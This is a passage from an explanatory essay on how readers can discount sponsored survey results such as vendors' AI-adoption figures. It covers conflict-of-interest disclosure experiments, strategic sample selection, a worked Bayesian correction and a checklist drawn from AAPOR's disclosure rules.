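Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, but by less than an extra $2.50, so disclosure increased their errors and lowered their earnings. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the thesis calls moral licensing.

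The average answer after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because people tended to underestimate the jars' value and inflated advice pushed their answers up. Individual answers were also more scattered, so the typical error grew even as the average improved. A second experiment used house prices, which people judged better. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $236,000 when nobody disclosed their interest and $255,000 when they had to disclose it themselves.

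It is hard to know how far this applies outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments disagree and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may limit the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A survey sponsor has less freedom than an adviser who can write down any number. Still, a vendor that expects readers to halve its figures has a reason to publish higher ones, and if it does, a discount calculated from its past surveys will be too small.

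Even a blunt warning may not stop a number from influencing a reader who has already seen it. In another experiment in Cain's thesis, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States, which was 281 million, after seeing a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some learned that the suggestions came from a person trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Readers of a sponsored survey would therefore do well to write down a guess before looking at the headline.

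### When the reader knows how the sponsor chose

Sometimes a reader can work out the right discount exactly. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare two readers who see the same number of results. One sees results drawn at random, while the other sees the highest results from a larger set and knows how large that set was. The second reader isn't always worse off.

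Take the case of one published result, which equals the truth plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that a single error is below x. The highest of k independent errors is below x only if all k of them are, so its probability is

F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)^k.

In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that increasing k helps the reader if the graph of log(−log F(x)) curves downwards throughout, and harms the reader if it curves upwards throughout. The graph curves downwards for errors that follow a bell curve, and upwards for exponential errors, which are mostly small but have a long tail of large ones on the high side. For the Gumbel distribution, the graph is a straight line and selection makes no difference.

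The condition determines whether the highest result is more predictable than a randomly chosen one, or less. A reader who knows k, the number of results, can subtract the highest result's average excess, so only the remaining spread matters. The table shows the average excess and the remaining spread for the highest of five results, in standard deviations of a single result.

| Shape of the errors | Average excess | Spread after subtracting it |
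|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Gumbel | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 1.28 | 1.21 |

If a sponsor publishes the best of five honest surveys of 1,000 people, as in the earlier example, a reader who knows this can subtract the average excess of 1.8 points. The corrected result has a typical error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 for one survey picked at random and 0.7 for the average of all five.

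The advantage depends on knowing k. If the sponsor is equally likely to have run one survey or five, and the reader can't tell which, the spread rises from 0.67 to 1.03, slightly worse than that of a single random survey. The draft shows that not knowing k generally hurts the reader, though they can sometimes still do better than with random data.

How the sponsor selects surveys also matters. Di Tillio and colleagues find that publishing any survey that clears a threshold, instead of the best of a fixed number, harms the reader in important cases, including when errors follow a bell curve. Their main result doesn't cover single yes-or-no answers, such as whether a hand-picked customer is satisfied.

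Selection can help even a reader who doesn't suspect it, if that reader is hard to convince. Imagine a manager who buys an AI product only if one survey gives a very good result. A bad product gets such a result 2% of the time and a good one 16%. If the vendor secretly runs two surveys and shows the better one, the chances rise to 4% for a bad product and 29% for a good one. If good and bad products are equally common, the extra good purchases outweigh the extra bad ones even when a bad purchase costs the manager five times as much as missing a good one.

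A reader may also want to tolerate some selection, because a sponsor that can't choose among its results may not pay for any research. None of this applies to a leading question, which adds the same error to all five surveys.

### A worked discount

In this illustrative example, a vendor reports that 60% of businesses use AI. Its past figures averaged 30 points above official ones, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap similar to the one between Amazon's figures and official ones. Before seeing the report, the reader's estimate, or prior, is 25%, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. The reader therefore thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the truth is between 15% and 35%.

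The reader first subtracts the usual excess:

60 − 30 = 30.

The corrected report and the prior then need weights. If their errors are independent, the corrected report's weight is

prior uncertainty² / (prior uncertainty² + report uncertainty²) = 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5,

and the new estimate is

25 + 0.5 × (30 − 25) = 27.5%.

The report has shifted the reader's estimate by only 2.5 points, but it has also reduced the reader's uncertainty to about 7 points.

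Giving the report less weight isn't enough. Giving the uncorrected 60% half the weight would produce an estimate of 42.5%. General distrust of the kind that Barrios and colleagues measured doesn't indicate whether a figure is too high or too low, so it can't replace the subtraction.

A larger sample barely changes the answer. The next table compares 1,000 respondents with 17,000, the number of businesses behind Amazon's European figure.

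| | 1,000 respondents | 17,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Uncertainty of the corrected report | 10.1 points | 10.0 points |
| Weight of the corrected report | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| Estimate | 27.47% | 27.50% |
| Estimate if the reader assumes no bias | 59.2% | 60.0% |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the bias, and the 16,000 extra respondents only draw a trusting reader slightly closer to the wrong answer.

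The assumed bias matters far more. Because the report has half the weight, each 10-point error in the assumed bias moves the estimate by 5 points.

| Bias subtracted | Corrected report | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60% | 42.5% |
| 20 points | 40% | 32.5% |
| 30 points | 30% | 27.5% |
| 40 points | 20% | 22.5% |

The first row, which assumes the report has no bias, is suspect. The report and the prior are 35 points apart, but their combined uncertainties imply an expected gap of about 14. Either the prior is badly wrong or the report is biased, and choosing a value between them corrects neither problem.

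If the vendor's record is less consistent, the report deserves less weight. With a past excess of 30 points, give or take 20, its weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 26%. If the vendor has no record, the reader can borrow a figure from sponsors with similar interests, as a lender might use the past errors of forecasts made for toll-road bidders, but should then allow for more uncertainty.

The official figures could also be wrong. Suppose they were 7 points too low, which is about how much the US Census Bureau's result rose when it broadened its question. The vendor's real excess would then be 23 points and its corrected figure 37%. If the reader's prior came from the same official figures, it should also rise, from 25% to 32%. The estimate would then be 34.5%, 7 points higher than before. Using two sources does not reduce this error, because both depend on the same official figures,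 and the true uncertainty is more than 7 points.

Finally, subtracting percentage points works badly near 0% and 100%. If the same vendor reported 20%, the corrected figure would be −10%. The odds formula avoids this. If the vendor once reported 55% when the official figure was 25%, its odds were 3.7 times too high. Dividing the odds by 3.7 turns 60% into 29%, close to the 30% above. It turns 20% into 6% and 90% into 71%.

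The 30-point discount for the sponsor already includes everything that made the vendor's earlier surveys differ from official ones, such as the panel, the wording and the choice of what to publish. Subtracting another 10 points for the opt-in panel would count the panel's effect twice.

### Results that go against the sponsor's interest

The same reasoning can make a sponsored result more convincing than an independent one. Suppose a survey of a good product comes out favourable 80% of the time, and a survey of a bad product 30%. The vendor runs five surveys, each independent of the others, and publishes the most favourable. The table shows how strongly a result supports one explanation over the other, that the product is good or that it is bad.

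| Published result | One independent survey | Vendor's best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2.7 to 1 that the product is good | 1.2 to 1 that the product is good |
| Unfavourable | 3.5 to 1 that the product is bad | 525 to 1 that the product is bad |

The ratios assume that the reader had no view beforehand. A favourable result from this vendor is almost worthless, because even a bad product will usually get at least one favourable result in five surveys. An unfavourable result means that all five surveys went badly.

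Real cases are less clear, because the vendor may have run only one survey or felt obliged to publish. The errors in the five surveys may also be correlated. In 2020, polls released by Donald Trump's own side made his position look worse than it was, because polls of every kind shared an error that year. Knowing which result a sponsor wants helps a reader guess the direction of that sponsor's bias, but not the direction of an error that all the surveys share.

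The Dutch psychiatrists made only partial use of this clue. They rated a trial about 0.8 points more credible when it found the new drug no better than an old one, with worse side effects, than when it favoured the new drug. But the difference was much the same whether or not a company had paid for the trial, so they gave a company-funded trial no extra credit for going against its funder.

A disappointing figure can still serve a sponsor's interest, and McKinsey, NANDA and Enterprise Nation all had uses for one. A better test is whether the sponsor would have preferred a different number, given what it sells.

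A report may print a number that goes against its sponsor beside an explanation that doesn't. The heart attacks in the Vioxx trial were bad news for Merck, but the theory that naproxen protected the heart was good news. Readers should have given the heart attack figures more credit than the theory. IDC's report for Microsoft similarly put a fall in the average return on AI under a heading about a plateau.

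### Questions to put to a report

AAPOR revised its disclosure rules in 2026. The rules bind only its members, so a software company that publishes its own survey can ignore them, but readers can still use them as a checklist. The World Association for Public Opinion Research reviewed AAPOR's rules when it updated its own code (WAPOR, 2021), and the British Polling Council also requires its members to publish details of their methods. The order below puts the reader's own expectations first, because they are hard to recall once the reader has seen the headline.

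1. What did the reader expect before seeing the result, and how confidently? No disclosure rule can help with this, and a guess made after reading "60%" will probably be too high.

2. Who paid, and which answer would help them? AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires researchers to name the sponsor, whoever carried out the work and, if different, the original source of the money. A trade association's survey may turn out to have one large company behind it.

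3. What exactly did the survey ask? AAPOR requires the exact wording and answer options, along with any earlier material that could reasonably be expected to influence the answers. This would cover the 20 questions about highways that came before the one on petrol tax. If the question measures something else, such as whether anyone at a firm has ever tried AI, the reader should treat the result as an answer to that question before thinking about a discount.

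4. Who could have ended up in the sample? According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), researchers must now state whether they used a probability sample, a non-probability sample, AI-generated responses or a mixture. They must also describe the lists or panels they drew on and how they recruited people.

5. How many people answered, and how much selection would change the conclusion? The new rules require the number of human responses, so that a sponsor can't count AI-generated answers as people. The odds formula does the rest. If AI users were twice as likely as others to take part, a reported 60% becomes 43%, and if they were three times as likely, it becomes 33%.

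6. What might the sponsor have left out? Disclosure rules are weakest here, because they don't cover results that a client keeps private. The reader can still look for questions whose answers don't appear, subgroups that replace the overall result, and definitions that changed since the last edition.

7. How did the sponsor's earlier figures compare with better ones? The answer supplies the bias and its uncertainty for the calculation above. It also shows whether the supposedly better source has problems of its own.

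8. Which results would the sponsor have preferred not to find? These deserve a smaller discount than the headline, and sometimes none.

9. Could the remaining uncertainty change a decision? In the worked example, the estimate is 27.5%, give or take 7. A manager who would buy AI only if most rivals already used it doesn't need a more precise figure, because 50% is more than three standard deviations away. One who would buy at 30% needs a better survey.
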